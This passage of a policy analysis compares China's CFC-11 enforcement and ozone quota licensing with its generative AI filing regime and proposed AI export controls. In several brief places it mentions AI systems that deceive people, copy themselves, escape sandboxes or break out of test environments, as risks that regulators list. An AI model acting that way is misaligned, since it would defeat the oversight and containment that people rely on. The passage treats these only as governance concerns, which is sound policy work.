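The government was already acting at home. In a report that UNEP later circulated, China said it had demolished two illegal plants in July 2018. One, in Liaoning province, stood behind a seafood workshop and contained 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The other, in Henan, occupied an idle building at a machinery company, where inspectors found 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11.

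From August to October 2018, MEE ran an enforcement campaign (a short burst of inspections ordered from Beijing) in every province. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies but used portable detectors at only 394, and tested only some batches there. They found products containing CFC-11 at just ten companies, which is less reassuring given how few they tested. After laboratories repeated the tests, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan.

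That November China admitted to the other parties that it had an "extremely weak ODS [ozone-depleting substances] monitoring system", but it still disputed the scale of the problem. In May 2019 the ministry's spokesman, Liu Youbin, said that earlier investigations had not found large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam. Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that the estimates for eastern China could be off by nearly 50 per cent because there were too few measuring stations. Rigby replied that his team had already allowed for an uncertainty of plus or minus about 3,000 tonnes, and that a smaller increase could hardly explain the measurements.

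The same month, the authorities shut down a third illegal plant, also in Henan, which held 13 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 70 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. A second campaign followed from June to August. This time MEE sent its own officers to 11 key provinces and municipalities to work alongside local inspectors. They visited 656 companies, tested products at 322, and sent samples from 37 for further laboratory tests. Those 37 were about 11.5 per cent of the companies tested, although some of their samples may have turned out to be clean. In the first campaign, inspectors had found CFC-11 products at about 2.5 per cent of the companies they tested.

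An unannounced visit during the second campaign led to China's first successful prosecution for illegal use of an ozone-depleting chemical, according to Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case*. Minghe Thermal Insulation Material, a company in Huzhou, had bought and used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years. The court fined the company 700,000 yuan. It also fined the company's legal representative 50,000 yuan and sentenced him to ten months in prison. Police arrested four people from Shandong, Henan and Jiangsu who had supplied the chemical.

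The authorities recovered more than 1.4 million yuan of Minghe's profit as well. If that was its whole gain, the company lost 2.1 million yuan by being caught. A firm that cared only about money would break even if it expected the authorities to catch it two times in three:

2.1 million × 2/3 = 1.4 million yuan

Cheating would still be profitable at any lower risk of detection. The threat of prison gives managers another reason not to cheat, but it too works only if they think an inspector might come and test the drums.

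### The decline, and how much credit the campaigns deserve

Emissions fell quickly. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. A separate team led by Sunyoung Park, a geochemist at Kyungpook National University, again used the stations at Gosan and Hateruma. According to Science News, the team found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 less than its annual average for 2014 to 2017. EIA's *Major Climate Win* (2021) notes that the two teams' papers attributed 60 per cent of the global decline to China.

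The campaigns could have ended a trade that was already shrinking. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* notes that eastern China had also emitted unusual amounts of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can both escape while a plant is making CFC-11. Emissions of those two gases fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. Illegal production was therefore probably declining in 2017 and 2018, and the decline may have started before the first study came out in May 2018.

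The evidence from prices is also mixed. An industry insider told Caixin that the crackdown had briefly raised the price of CFC-11, but that the price had since fallen. A lasting shortage should have kept it up. But buyers may have left the market once they knew that inspectors carried detectors, which would also have lowered the price.

### How much the inspectors missed

China's inspectors found tens of tonnes of CFC-11 at illegal plants, while the atmosphere implied thousands of tonnes a year. The main figures are these:

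| What was measured | CFC-11, in tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at one Henan plant, July 2018 | 29.9 | UNEP |
| Stock at another Henan plant, May 2019 | 13 | UNEP |
| Minghe's purchases over three years | 849.5 | Cooling Post |
| Output of one Shandong company in about a year | 1,102 | Caixin |
| Rise in eastern China's yearly emissions | 7,000 ± 3,000 | Caixin |
| EIA's estimate of China's yearly emissions | 10,307 to 12,165 | Yang |

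Part of the gap arises because inspectors counted what was in a building on the day they arrived, while the scientists estimated emissions over a year. If the first Henan plant had sold and replaced its 29.9 tonnes every week, it would have made about 1,550 tonnes a year, but nobody knows how often the plant turned over its stock.

Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who served on a scientific committee of the treaty, raised a more serious objection when he asked who could be using so much illegal CFC-11, and where. Foam traps most of its blowing agent. Caixin gives a rule of thumb that one tonne escapes for every ten that manufacturers use, so 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions would require using about 70,000 extra tonnes. By comparison, China's entire production quota for HCFC-141b was just over 60,000 tonnes.

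His figure depends heavily on the share that escapes:

use = emissions ÷ share that escapes

The measured emissions imply that 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 were used a year if one-tenth escaped, or 21,000 tonnes if one-third did. Hu was probably right that use never reached 70,000 tonnes a year. Four years at that rate would have left about 250,000 tonnes in new foam, but estimates based on atmospheric measurements put the extra stock in eastern China at no more than 112,000 tonnes in 2019. This gap is a reason to doubt the one-tenth rule for this trade and doesn't show that the measured emissions were wrong, since leaks from crude underground plants would have added to the losses from foam.

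The known cases also make the larger numbers easier to believe. Minghe bought about 283 tonnes a year, so 35 buyers of its size would have used nearly 10,000 tonnes a year. Seven producers like the one in Shandong could have made more than 7,000 tonnes. Yang takes the small size of the three plants that inspectors found as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFC production. That seems too optimistic, because Minghe alone had bought almost 20 times as much CFC-11 as the inspectors found in those plants. In July 2021, EIA (2021) still said that nobody knew the exact scale of the emissions, or how much CFC-11 remained in foams and other products.

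### What China changed afterwards

The ozone regulation punished anyone who produced a controlled substance without a quota licence, but MEE no longer issued licences for ordinary CFC-11 production. An illegal producer might have argued that the rule covered only chemicals for which a firm could still get a licence. MEE settled the question in September 2019 with a legal opinion that producing "without a licence" included making a chemical that China had already phased out, and the 2024 amendment put this into the regulation itself. An AI licence would need a similar rule for activities that no laboratory could get permission to carry out.

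The ministry also developed standard methods for finding CFC-11 in blends and finished foam, gave the provinces 50 portable detectors, and built six regional testing laboratories, with two more under way in Hebei and Henan. Ten licensed producers of HCFC-22 set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production, sales or use. Legal producers lose sales to cheap illegal chemicals, so they have a commercial reason to help with enforcement.

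The most promising change was further up the supply chain, at the chemical plants that generate carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. In 2019 China had only 16 companies that generated it. MEE required them to install meters that record how much they produce, and from June 2019 it stationed inspectors at all 16 in two-week shifts. Watching 16 plants is much easier than testing every drum of white agent in the country. It could also reveal a large diversion, because each tonne of CFC-11 requires at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. A trade of 10,000 tonnes a year would therefore need more than 11,000 tonnes of it.

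China was slower to build an independent check on these records. In 2019 it planned to start building a network of air-monitoring stations for ozone-depleting chemicals in 2021 and to begin measurements in 2022. In 2024, Yang still treated a robust domestic network as something China needed to develop. Some Chinese data does exist. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports measurements of carbon tetrachloride from two sites in Zhejiang, which pick up emissions from that province and its neighbours better than the Gosan station does.

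The higher penalties took even longer. China told the treaty's members in 2019 that it would finish revising the regulation in 2020, but the State Council did not issue the amendment until January 2024. The new maximum fine of 5 million yuan would have raised the Shandong producer's penalty from 907 yuan a tonne to about 4,540. A fine that size can deter a producer who expects to be caught, but the CFC-11 trade had flourished mainly because producers didn't expect to be caught.

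Yang concludes that China dealt with the immediate breach effectively but did not solve the long-term problem. Monitoring was weak, and Yang points out that registration had not covered the whole supply chain. Even good monitoring may push illegal producers to places with fewer instruments. Yang therefore wants regulators to work more with the public and with groups such as the Environmental Investigation Agency, which the Ministry of Ecology and Environment invited to discussions and events after the scandal.

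### HFC-23 and the limits of the repair

China soon came under suspicion over another gas. Yang reports that monitoring has detected unexpected emissions of HFC-23 since 2022. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas and an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. At the 2024 treaty meeting, the United States proposed a decision on these emissions, China responded with its own draft, and the parties agreed on a final text. Yang also mentions rising levels of methyl bromide, the pesticide that China had been slow to give up.

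None of this proves a new breach. China is the first country suspected whenever an irregular emission appears because it is the largest producer of these chemicals. But if the HFC-23 came from licensed factories, it would expose a different weakness. A plant could stay within its HCFC-22 quota and still release HFC-23 that it should have destroyed, since the quota counts only the main product.

Under an earlier carbon-credit scheme, producers could earn credits by burning the by-product HFC-23, and Yang notes that this gave them a reason to make more of it. The feedstock exemption creates further uncertainty, because when a chemical can escape from a lawful process, finding it in the air does not show that someone has broken the rules. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production*, published in December 2024, compared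 the emissions expected from permitted activities with what the atmosphere contains.

### A long failure and a fast recovery

Unexpected CFC-11 emissions began around 2013, and the first study of them appeared in May 2018. By 2019, emissions from eastern China were back to roughly their earlier level. These dates support describing the affair either as a failure that lasted about five years or as a repair that took little more than one.

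Considerable evidence supports the optimistic account. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls the quick detection of the problem an important scientific success. China found illegal plants within weeks of receiving EIA's information, and Yang judges that its later measures met all the recommendations in EIA's report. The recovery also shows that Chinese officials could control small firms scattered across many provinces when Beijing made it a priority. A few large AI laboratories might be easier to control than hundreds of foam makers.

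But we can infer little from the speed of the recovery about how long the trade would have continued if nobody outside China had noticed. The treaty relied on production figures from governments, and China's figures did not include the illegal plants' output. Provincial officials had found some of those plants years earlier, but no wider search followed. China also faced no formal finding or penalty under the treaty, so the pressure to act came from publicity and other governments.

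The treaty's members asked their scientific panel to find the gaps in global monitoring, and in 2024 they approved US$400,000 to assess sites for new stations. In effect, they admitted that national licensing needs an outside check. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect CFC-11 without asking China for access because the gas drifted to them. An AI agreement would need some other way to discover what a laboratory had left out of its reports.

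## Whether generative AI filing is a licence

Filing works like a licence for a company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public, because officials must test the chatbot first and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. Chinese law does not call filing a licence, however, and a company whose app only connects to a model already on the regulator's list goes through a much lighter procedure. The CAC also sets no limit on how many services it accepts or how much computing their developers may use, so filing lacks the yearly limit that makes an ozone quota useful for carrying out a treaty.

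### How a notice after launch became a review before it

The CAC started with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, posts or goods a user sees. Its rules of March 2022 covered services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Article 24 gave a provider ten working days after starting its service to enter its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and other details in an online registry. Bit Wise takes this deadline as a sign that the CAC intended simple registration, since the service was already running when the provider filed. Article 27 separately required a security assessment.

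In late 2022 the government extended these duties to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, images, sound or video. Article 19 of the new rules applies both to the company offering the service and to any company supplying its technology, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). A developer that does both may need to file the same model twice. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for its business products.

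Since 15 August 2023, according to the State Council's gazette, generative AI has had its own rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued jointly. Article 17 requires providers of public-facing services that can sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The written rules therefore put chatbots in the same registry as video recommendation algorithms.

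In practice, the CAC added a second procedure to the ordinary algorithm filing. Chinese lawyers speak of a "dual registration system", in which a company completes the algorithm filing and then, for many public products, a far more demanding generative AI filing. In the summer of 2023 some of them called the new step "security assessment 2.0", because officials were using a 2018 procedure for new technologies that also involved the police. The CAC soon began running the review alone. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had started first and that formal law-making "may follow later".

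### One chatbot on its way to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. Bit Wise worked out what would happen next from official documents and from interviews, between April and June 2024, with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The procedure was changing quickly and the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted, so the details might differ for another company.

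The company first completes the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. It then prepares for the generative AI filing, either on its own initiative or because the CAC asks for it (the lawyers disagreed about which). It tests the model against official criteria and writes a security self-assessment. It submits this with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

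Next, the company creates accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so that officials can test the chatbot before the public uses it. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests to other organisations. Nobody outside the process knows exactly what the testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected politically and socially sensitive content to come first. Some provincial offices may run their own tests, while others only forward the documents to Beijing.

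If the answers do not satisfy the officials, the company adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it can always make another correction. This may leave an unsuccessful company worse off than a refusal would, since a company still correcting its chatbot has no refusal to challenge in court, as a rejected licence applicant would.

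Once the officials accept the filing, the provincial office announces it and the CAC adds the service to its national list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product. The CAC reminded providers of this in its November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Officials continue to supervise AI companies after launch, staying in contact with them much as they do with social media platforms. Under September 2025 guidelines, providers should immediately report serious incidents that, for example, occur five times within 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a lawyers' review of the year's AI rules.

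The company must also file changes. Apple had to do this to extend Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, to tablets and laptops in China. It completed the filing in November 2026, according to a headline carried with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were already on its list. AI companies update their models much more often than that. Some new versions may appear as new filings, but most updates are probably released without a new review in Beijing.

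### The tests behind the filing

The official criteria come from TC260, a standards committee whose members include officials, universities and AI companies. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

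The company prepares a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, check whether the chatbot refuses the right things. One contains questions it should decline. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and culture. The company then draws samples and calculates its scores:

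| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with keywords and software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
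| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose the Hangzhou company finds 130 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Its score of 87 per cent is too low, so it trains the chatbot to be more cautious and reduces the unacceptable answers to 60. But the cautious version declines 30 of the 300 questions that it should answer, or 10 per cent. That is twice the document's limit, so the company has to train the model again.

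These tests depend heavily on the company's honesty and skill. The company writes the questions and can mark the answers itself or hire an outside assessor. Three senior people must sign the report. The minimum sizes for the keyword list and the main question bank are only recommendations, so missing them does not affect the report's overall conclusion. A company may also report that it meets the requirements only in part, if it explains why. The CAC has to judge whether that is good enough, and its officials can use the test accounts to check the company's claims with their own questions.

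The document also tells companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. These are much closer to the dangers that an international agreement might address. But TC260 gives no questions or pass marks for them, so a company can score well without measuring them. In April 2025 China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies need not follow unless another rule or an official requires it.

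### Zhang and Sheehan's disagreement

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe this system in nearly opposite ways. Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan writes that officials came to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

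Bit Wise, who quotes both, tried to settle the question. The article found that regulators can keep public products offline, which supports Sheehan's view. Its evidence comes from only a few lawyers in one spring, and Sheehan commented on a draft, so the article is not a fully independent check on his view. But the lawyers had direct experience of the process, and they described test accounts and repeated rounds of correction, which a mere registration would not need.

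Zhang may well be right about many firms. The process ends with the algorithm filing for a large share of products. A lawyer who mostly advised companies with such products would naturally describe it as registration, but a lawyer for a company with a consumer chatbot would describe it differently.

Under the Guangxi government's test, a requirement is a disguised licence if approval must come before the activity. The review of a new public chatbot built on a company's own model meets that test. The original algorithm filing does not, because the 2022 rules let a company launch before it files.

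The label still matters legally because the Interim Measures rank too low to create a national licence. If the CAC called its review a licence, companies could ask what authority it had to require one and demand the deadlines and written reasons that the Administrative Licensing Law gives applicants. The CAC avoids both challenges by calling the review a filing.

This informality could help an international agreement, because the CAC could start asking laboratories for more information without waiting for new legislation, as it did when it created the second filing. But the CAC could also let a favoured company through on easier terms, and other governments would find it hard to tell because there would be no published decision to examine.

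### What has changed since the 2024 interviews

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings. The agency was considering sorting models by risk so that fewer would need the full review. It has since separated products by how they use a model, which should have a similar effect on its workload. A company that connects its app to a model already on the CAC's list completes an application registration with the local cyberspace office.

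According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies updated in August 2026, a company needs the full filing if it develops a model, fine-tunes one or runs one independently, but only the application registration if it directly uses someone else's filed model. Sabio's employer has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps foreign companies publish apps in China, but his account of the two tracks matches the CAC's notices.

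Application registration, the lighter track, is growing faster than full filing. Full filings outnumbered registrations in the first half of 2026, but the order reversed from July. In September and October there were 224 new registrations and 133 new filings. Zhang's description therefore fits a growing share of the products on the market, but the developers of the underlying models still face the procedure that Sheehan described.

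The CAC has also widened the range of products it reviews, most recently to include AI services that run on a phone and one that imitates human companionship. Filing now also helps developers win customers. 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, a guide for a Beijing development zone, describes subsidies that cover up to half of an organisation's cost of using an AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. Only models that have been through the CAC's filing qualify, so a developer that never files would lose these customers to its competitors even if no inspector noticed.

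A larger legal change may come from a draft the CAC published in July 2026, which would revise the State Council's 2000 rules on internet information services. Article 8 of the draft would bar anyone from running such a service without approval from the telecommunications authorities. Companies that connect websites to the internet would have to check the approval number and refuse anyone without one.

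金羊网's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft would also require a security assessment for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people. The draft would add a separate section on AI, which the State Council's current rules lack. Article 59 would require training data to come from lawful sources and training to conform to socialist core values, and Article 60 would require labels on AI-generated content. By late August the State Council had not announced that it had adopted the draft.

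This would not turn the CAC's filing into a licence for models. The approval in Article 8 is for running an online service, and a different agency would grant it. But the duty to do a security assessment would move from departmental rules into an administrative regulation, which ranks high enough to create a licence. If the State Council later wanted a licence for AI models, it could add one to a regulation that already covered AI companies.

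### Why the counts give no refusal rate

The CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have completed filing. The totals for the first two years come from *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), which draws on a CAC report. Later figures come from the agency's notices and news coverage of them, including MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

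The figure for the end of 2025 has to be worked out backwards. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 new filings in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 in March and April. A further 120 services completed filing in May and June, which brought the total to 988. The total at the end of 2025 was therefore

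988 − 120 − 72 − 48 = 748.

The same method gives 435 application registrations by that date.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| End of 2024 | 302 | – | Cui |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | Calculated from the CAC's notices |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 钛媒体 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

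The CAC accepted 238 services in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The faster pace could mean that the review has become easier, that more companies are applying or that the CAC has hired more reviewers. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were among the services the CAC had accepted by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), so the system reaches leading developers as well as small ones.

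To work out how often officials turn companies down, one would need this fraction:

refusal rate = applications refused ÷ applications decided

The CAC publishes neither number, so the size of its list doesn't show how selective the CAC is. It added 133 entries in September and October 2026. That total would be the same whether 150 companies had applied and nearly all had succeeded, or 400 had applied and two-thirds had been refused or were still waiting.

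Even a full list of applications would not solve the problem, because a company that is still correcting its model has been neither accepted nor refused. A better measure might be the time from a company's first submission to its acceptance, including unfinished cases. About 45 per cent of the 305 models that 36kr counted in May 2024 had completed filing, but the CAC had not necessarily turned down the others. If none of the 60 academic models had applied, about 56 per cent of the remaining models had completed filing, and the developers of some of those may not have applied either.

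ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), a news agency report on the latest notice, explains that the CAC's totals count services, so they differ from the number of models developed or companies in the industry. Baidu's two entries for ERNIE in the algorithm registry show how one model can appear more than once. A treaty inspector would learn very little from the figure of 1,245 about how many organisations could train a frontier model.

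### Penalties and removals

Officials act against companies that launch without filing. In July 2024, authorities in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without completing a security assessment or filing, and ordered them to stop the service. Mondaq reports that unfiled models were among the first targets of a national campaign in 2025. In Shanghai, officials had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, remove unfiled AI products and unauthorised tools for copying faces and voices. By June 2025, the city's platforms and AI companies had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline and acted against over 1,400 accounts.

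The CAC began another campaign in April 2026, again targeting missing filings and registrations, among other things. In the first stage, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. That is more than six times the 2,200 services and applications on the CAC's two lists at the end of October.

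The comparison is rough because the campaign also covered weak content filters, tampering with training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Many of the 14,000 products may have been small agents that did not need their own filing, and the CAC has not said how many had skipped a required one. Even so, the campaign would hardly have reached that number if the review before launch had kept most non-compliant products off the market.

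Platforms now help with enforcement. Huawei's app store has added a check for generative AI filing and content labels. This resembles how customs officers enforce ozone licences at the border, since an app developer has to get past the store to reach most of its users. The check doesn't cover products distributed in other ways.

Large companies have also faced penalties, though mild ones. In April 2026 regulators found that three ByteDance products (the video editor Jianying, the companion chatbot Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng) had not properly labelled AI-generated content. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) reports that officials summoned the company, ordered it to correct the problem, issued warnings and demanded strict treatment of the staff responsible. They announced no fine and did not take the products offline.

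Fines in the AI rules are small for companies of this size. Under the 2022 rules, a provider can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it fails to explain publicly how its algorithm works and either refuses to correct this or commits a serious breach. The lawyers writing for Mondaq knew of no company that had yet paid such a fine. Regulators can also use broader laws with heavier penalties, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which they cited against ByteDance. But a company with a popular chatbot has much more to fear from an order to suspend the service, because users can switch to a competitor the same day.

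### Filing beside a quota licence

The two systems differ most in what officials can do after they have said yes:

| | Ozone quota licence | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | State Council regulation | Joint rules of seven agencies, and CAC practice |
| Timing | Firm applies by 31 October; MEE decides by 20 December | Officials test before launch, with no fixed end to the rounds of correction |
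| Quantity | A stated number of tonnes for a stated purpose | None |
| Renewal | Yearly | None; the company files changes |
| Inspection | Officials enter factories, check records and read meters | Officials study documents and try the service through test accounts |
| Penalty | 1 to 5 million yuan and demolition of equipment for producing without a licence | Usually a summons and an order to correct or stop; sometimes removal or a fine |

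Filing has the weaker legal basis, but this may be the easiest difference to fix. The CFC quotas also began with notices from the environment agency and got a firmer legal basis later. The State Council could give AI filing a firmer basis too, by decision or regulation, and the July draft suggests that it is already willing to set some AI duties at that level.

The lack of a quantity limit in the filing system would be harder to deal with. The CAC can accept one more chatbot without taking anything away from the companies already on its list, whereas MEE has to divide a fixed national total, so a larger share for one firm leaves less for the others. If an agreement capped the computing power that Chinese laboratories could use for training, somebody would have to divide that total between companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the CAC has never had to do in its reviews. The existing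 review would fit much better if the agreement instead set a safety test for each model, with no national total.

Yearly renewal also makes a quota licence easier to tighten, since MEE can reduce the quota in the next one. A chatbot's filing doesn't expire, so to impose a new international limit the CAC would have to order companies to refile or adjust services already running. It could probably do this quickly for a few leading developers, because it supervises them closely after launch.

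An ozone inspector can compare output with raw materials, stocks and sales, but the CAC's testers mainly see how a finished chatbot responds to questions, which reveals little about how much computing went into it. TC260's criteria already require a company to assess the chips, software and computing power behind its service, though the purpose is to check that supplies are secure. Adding the FLOP used in training to that assessment would be a small change to the paperwork. The CAC could then compare the figure with a limit, but at that stage it would be relying on the company's own reporting.

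The penalties for operating without permission may be closer in severity than the fines suggest. MEE can destroy the equipment of an unlicensed chemical plant, and the CAC can shut down an unfiled chatbot. Under the July draft, authorities could also blacklist serious offenders and bar them from providing internet services. These measures would hurt any company that depends on Chinese users, but they would give the CAC little leverage over a laboratory that trained a powerful model without offering it to the public.

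## Whether Chinese licensing covers what an AI agreement would limit

China controls AI models when a company offers them to the public in China and when the technology goes abroad. The export control is mostly new. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export licences for the most powerful models. One of its tests is the amount of computing used in training, which an international agreement might also use. No Chinese permit covers the period before release or export, when a laboratory trains a model and uses it for its own projects.

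### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could forbid any training run above a certain number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations used to train a model). This is the closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's limits in tonnes. Officials can compare a run's FLOP count with the limit before anyone knows what the model can do.

Governments might prefer to limit dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems or design biological weapons. These are closer to what worries them, but harder to measure, because someone has to test the finished model and a less skilled tester may miss some of them.

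A third option is to restrict how a company uses its models internally. A company can use a new model for its own research, including the design of its next model, months before releasing it to customers. An agreement could also restrict the release of open weights, the published parameters that let anyone download and run a model. A regulator cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, though it can order a company to switch off a chatbot.

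Finally, governments could require laboratories to report dangerous incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, and punish laboratories that don't.

### One rule followed through the system

Suppose governments agree that no company may use a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even internally, before an outside body has evaluated it for dangerous capabilities. Suppose also that a laboratory in Beijing has 50,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Its training run would cross the line after

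10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

From then on, the company could run the model only for the evaluators to test. Its engineers would probably want to use it immediately, for instance to write code, though the public launch might still be half a year away.

| Stage | Chinese permission or duty | Effect on the hypothetical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre | Project approval or filing, and an energy review; a telecoms licence if the owner sells data-centre services | Officials learn about the building and its electricity use, but do not approve particular models |
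| Training past 10^26 FLOP | No permit | The company need not tell anyone that it has crossed the line |
| Internal use | No permit | The company can break the rule without breaking Chinese licensing law |
| Generative AI filing | CAC review of a new public service | Officials test the chatbot's answers, perhaps months after internal use began |
| Public launch | Licence or registration for the website or app; filing number on display | No further evaluation of the model |
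| Open-weight release | Registration with MOFCOM if the technology is on the draft list; automatic licence proposed | Officials get a record of the release but do not require an evaluation |
| Deployment abroad | Registration now for listed transfers; automatic or ordinary licence proposed, depending on the route | Officials could refuse an ordinary licence; access through a website or API needs none |

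The gap in the middle of the table is deliberate. Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the rules behind generative AI filing, exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The laboratory's engineers could therefore use the model without filing it. Other laws, such as those on data and network security, would still apply, but they do not require anyone to evaluate the model before using it.

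A licence for ozone-depleting substances applies at a much earlier stage, production, so a factory can breach it without selling anything. An AI laboratory can train a model, which is the equivalent of production, and use it internally before the CAC's review begins.

The hypothetical rule would also need to address distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on its large model's answers. If training the smaller model took only 10^25 FLOP, the company might claim that the rule did not cover it, even though it had learned much of what the larger model could do. To prevent this, the drafters would have to count the compute used to train the larger model too, or require an evaluation of anything derived from that model.

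### What MOFCOM proposed in October 2026

China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It first published the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* in 2001 and had revised it four times by 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. By then the list included a few AI technologies. The 2020 revision had added AI interfaces and software that recommends content to individual users, according to *AI出海与出口管制*, a legal guide on Mondaq.

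On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 items to China's technology export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 items and require licences for the other 26. They would ban six of the AI items and require licences for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

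Public consultation closed on 15 November, but the ministries do not appear to have adopted the list by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still called the changes proposed, although the firm may have written it some weeks earlier. Only the registration requirement that came with the draft is in force.

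Some of the proposed bans directly address dangerous capabilities. According to Alex Colville, who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven, they would cover AI that is highly successful at generating and running malicious code, evading security software, escaping from sandboxes (sealed environments for testing software) and copying itself. The ministries would also ban exports of high-performance agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, if they serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Another ban would cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

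The items that need a licence include systems for finding software vulnerabilities, some AI chip designs, technology for computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of the most powerful general-purpose models. The last item matters most for an international agreement.

### Three tests for a powerful model

A model falls under this item if it meets any one of three tests:

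- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

Press reports disagreed about how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the controls as covering models that were trained on "important data" (a less sensitive class than core data) and that also had either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* treated size and world-leading ability as separate grounds for control and did not link either to important data.

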